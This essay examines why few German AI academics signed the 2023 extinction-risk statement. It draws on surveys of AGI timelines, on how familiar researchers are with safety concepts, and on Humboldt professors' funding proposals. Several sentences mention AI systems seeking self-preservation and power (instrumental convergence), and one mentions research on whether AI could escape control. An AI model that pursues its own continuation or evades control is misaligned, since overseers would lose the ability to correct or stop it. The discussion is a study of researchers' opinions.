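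The Extinction statement did not ask for a pause, so opposition to a pause can't explain why so few signed it. People may have objected to the comparison with nuclear war or to appearing beside the heads of AI companies, or they may never have been invited to sign. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the Pause letter about their motives, but nobody seems to have interviewed people who declined to sign. At least one researcher in Germany, Fred Hamprecht, warned of extinction in print but did not sign the statement, and he does not explain why in his essay.

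### How far away AGI seemed

Field asked whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42 per cent agreed. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Many academics disagreed that it was too far away, and the academics' average response was 3.18 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), barely above neutral.

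Doubts about the technology were more common. The AAAI, the main international association of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people, 19 per cent of them from Europe (AAAI 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who holds that view may still expect a different route to AGI to succeed soon.

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. The difference is in the expected direction, but it should be far larger if people are unworried mainly because AGI seems distant. However, the question did not mention a date, so some of those who agreed may have been thinking of the next century.

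Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, as ChatGPT spread, the year by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their estimates of the probability of extinction hardly changed. For the general version of the question, the median stayed at 5 per cent and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. Researchers who thought AI was coming sooner evidently did not conclude that it was more dangerous, though they may have come to see the danger as more urgent.

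The forecast dates are unreliable. Grace and colleagues got an answer of 2047 when they asked about the automation of all *tasks*, but 2116 when they asked about all *occupations*. Their respondents also expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. Academics who ignored the letters in 2023 because they believed AGI was decades away were sincere, but they were relying on a poorly founded forecast.

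In Germany, Hoos and Kersting both thought AGI was far off, but one signed and the other complained about the letters, so the expected date does little to explain who signed. By July 2026 even Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, had shorter timelines. Its *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) ("Making AGI preparedness a national priority") calls AGI between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, plausible but not certain. The surveys of researchers' beliefs are all older than that. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", but even those answers would predate most of the recent progress.

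### Knowledge of the safety literature

In Field's view, many sceptics are unconvinced because they have never encountered the arguments. Of the academics surveyed, 70 per cent had never heard the term *instrumental convergence* or did not know what it meant. It refers to the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself and gain power. The figure for *scalable oversight*, which covers ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, was 63 per cent.

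Respondents who knew more were less sceptical. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, who knew the literature and were very worried, and they alone could have produced part of the correlation. People may also read about the subject because they are already worried. And researchers can know the idea without recognising the term. Half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, which is much of what instrumental convergence means.

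Field's survey also included an experiment, the most direct test of this explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts: a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, one of two other warnings about powerful technology, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their answers barely changed, and Field could not show that any of the texts had an effect. The reading took only five minutes and only 87 people reached this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But if ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's passage should have changed respondents' answers more.

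Vincent Müller, a Humboldt professor in Erlangen, is a clear exception to this explanation. Years before the letters, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts about superintelligence. Few people in Germany are likely to have known the arguments better, but Müller is not among the signatories of the Extinction statement. In autumn 2023 he helped initiate a different appeal.

### What the Humboldt professors asked for

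On 27 and 28 September 2023, four months after the Extinction statement, the Humboldt professors for AI met in Aachen and agreed on seven recommendations to the federal government. The Humboldt Foundation's copy lists 20 professors who wrote and supported them. FAU, Müller's university, counted 19 because it left out Stefanie Jegelka of the Technical University of Munich.

The technological independence that the professors wanted had a high price, German and EU spending equivalent to what the United States and China invest. Besides broad research funding, they also asked for:

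- large computing and data centres built specially for AI
- more Humboldt professorships, with a wider range of candidates and especially more non-Germans
- German money for AI projects that the European Research Council had judged worthy of a grant but could not afford
- a committee or advisory board at the level of a minister or state secretary, so that more AI researchers could influence policy.

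None of the seven proposals mentions catastrophic risk, safety, alignment or regulation. Ethics comes up once, in a list of neighbouring disciplines that AI funding should include. Hoos said in FAU's announcement that he hoped the proposals would help the government spend its money efficiently and "avoid slipping further behind China and the USA".

Hoos had already signed both letters by then. Hector Geffner had signed the Pause letter, and he and André Platzer joined the Extinction statement between June 2023 and October 2024, so either may have signed it after the meeting. The recommendations do not show that the three changed their minds. A text that 20 people adopt unanimously contains only what nobody strongly opposes, and professors seeking ministry funding have good reason to talk about opportunities. The three may have raised safety and been overruled, or may have thought it belonged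 elsewhere.

Still, it would have been easy to add a demand that a small share of the new money go to safety research. A large majority of Grace and colleagues' respondents favoured more safety research, so the demand should not have been very controversial. Its absence suggests that nearly everyone in Aachen considered the subject unimportant compared with others, which fits the explanation that researchers had other priorities.

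### Funding and industry ties

The recommendations could also support a more cynical explanation. German AI policy had stressed competitiveness since 2018, and professors who hoped for funding might not have wanted to be on record as fearing the technology. Those whose laboratories worked with companies might not have wanted to alarm them. If so, researchers with less funding or fewer partnerships at stake should have signed more often.

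Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing the grants and company contracts of signatories with those of similar colleagues. The surveys allow only a rougher comparison, between people in industry and people at universities. Existential risk was the main worry of about 3 per cent in both groups, according to Responsible AI UK, and Grace and colleagues found a median extinction probability of 5 per cent in both. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers more often thought the public worries too much about AI. None of this closely matches the situation of a professor in Munich funded by a car maker, so it neither confirms nor refutes the explanation.

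Some influence from industry is plausible, since most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. But a grant determines what a group works on for three years, whereas signing a letter takes a minute and doesn't require anyone to change topic. Hutter, for example, signed both letters and continued to work on automating machine learning. Funding therefore better explains why Germany had so little safety research in 2023 than why so few researchers there signed.

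The interests involved also do not all favour the same side. The federal research ministry paid for the Karlsruhe project on whether AI could escape control, and Bitkom, whose members sell digital technology, now wants the state to prepare for AGI. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the Extinction statement.

### Careers in and out of Germany

Three of the eight AI academics in Germany who signed the Extinction statement hold Humboldt professorships, although only about 20 people in AI do. The award goes only to researchers working abroad, so the three may have picked up their concern, or the habit of signing such letters, in countries where both were more common. Hoos had spent 20 years in Canada, whose AI academics signed at a much higher rate than Germany's. Humboldt professors also have secure, generously funded posts and are well known enough for campaigners to approach.

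Three people are too few to show which of these explanations is right, or even that the pattern is more than chance. If Germany had 150 AI professors and eight of them signed at random, the chance that at least three were Humboldt professors would be about 1 in 14. With 300 professors, it would be about 1 in 87. The actual number of professors depends on whom one includes, and the signatories probably did not decide independently.

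Working in Aachen may matter more than holding a Humboldt professorship. Four of the 20 professors behind the recommendations worked at RWTH Aachen, and two of them, Hoos and Geffner, signed the Extinction statement. Of the 16 who worked elsewhere, only Platzer signed. The other 17 Humboldt professors had also come from abroad but did not sign. Ansgar Steland, who signed in Aachen but was not one of the 20, fits a local pattern better than an international one.

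The reverse explanation is that the Germans most worried about AI had already left, perhaps for the companies and institutes in Britain and North America that worked on the problem. The signature lists don't show whether this is true, because they give employers and not nationalities. Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they took their first degree, which puts a Berlin graduate in California in the same group as one who stayed in Berlin.

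Someone could test the idea by looking up where the academics who signed the Extinction statement studied. To bring Germany up to the British rate per inhabitant, the search would have to find about 16 German AI academics who signed from abroad, which is possible on such a long list. But France and the Netherlands had similarly few signatories for their size, so the same would have to be true of them.
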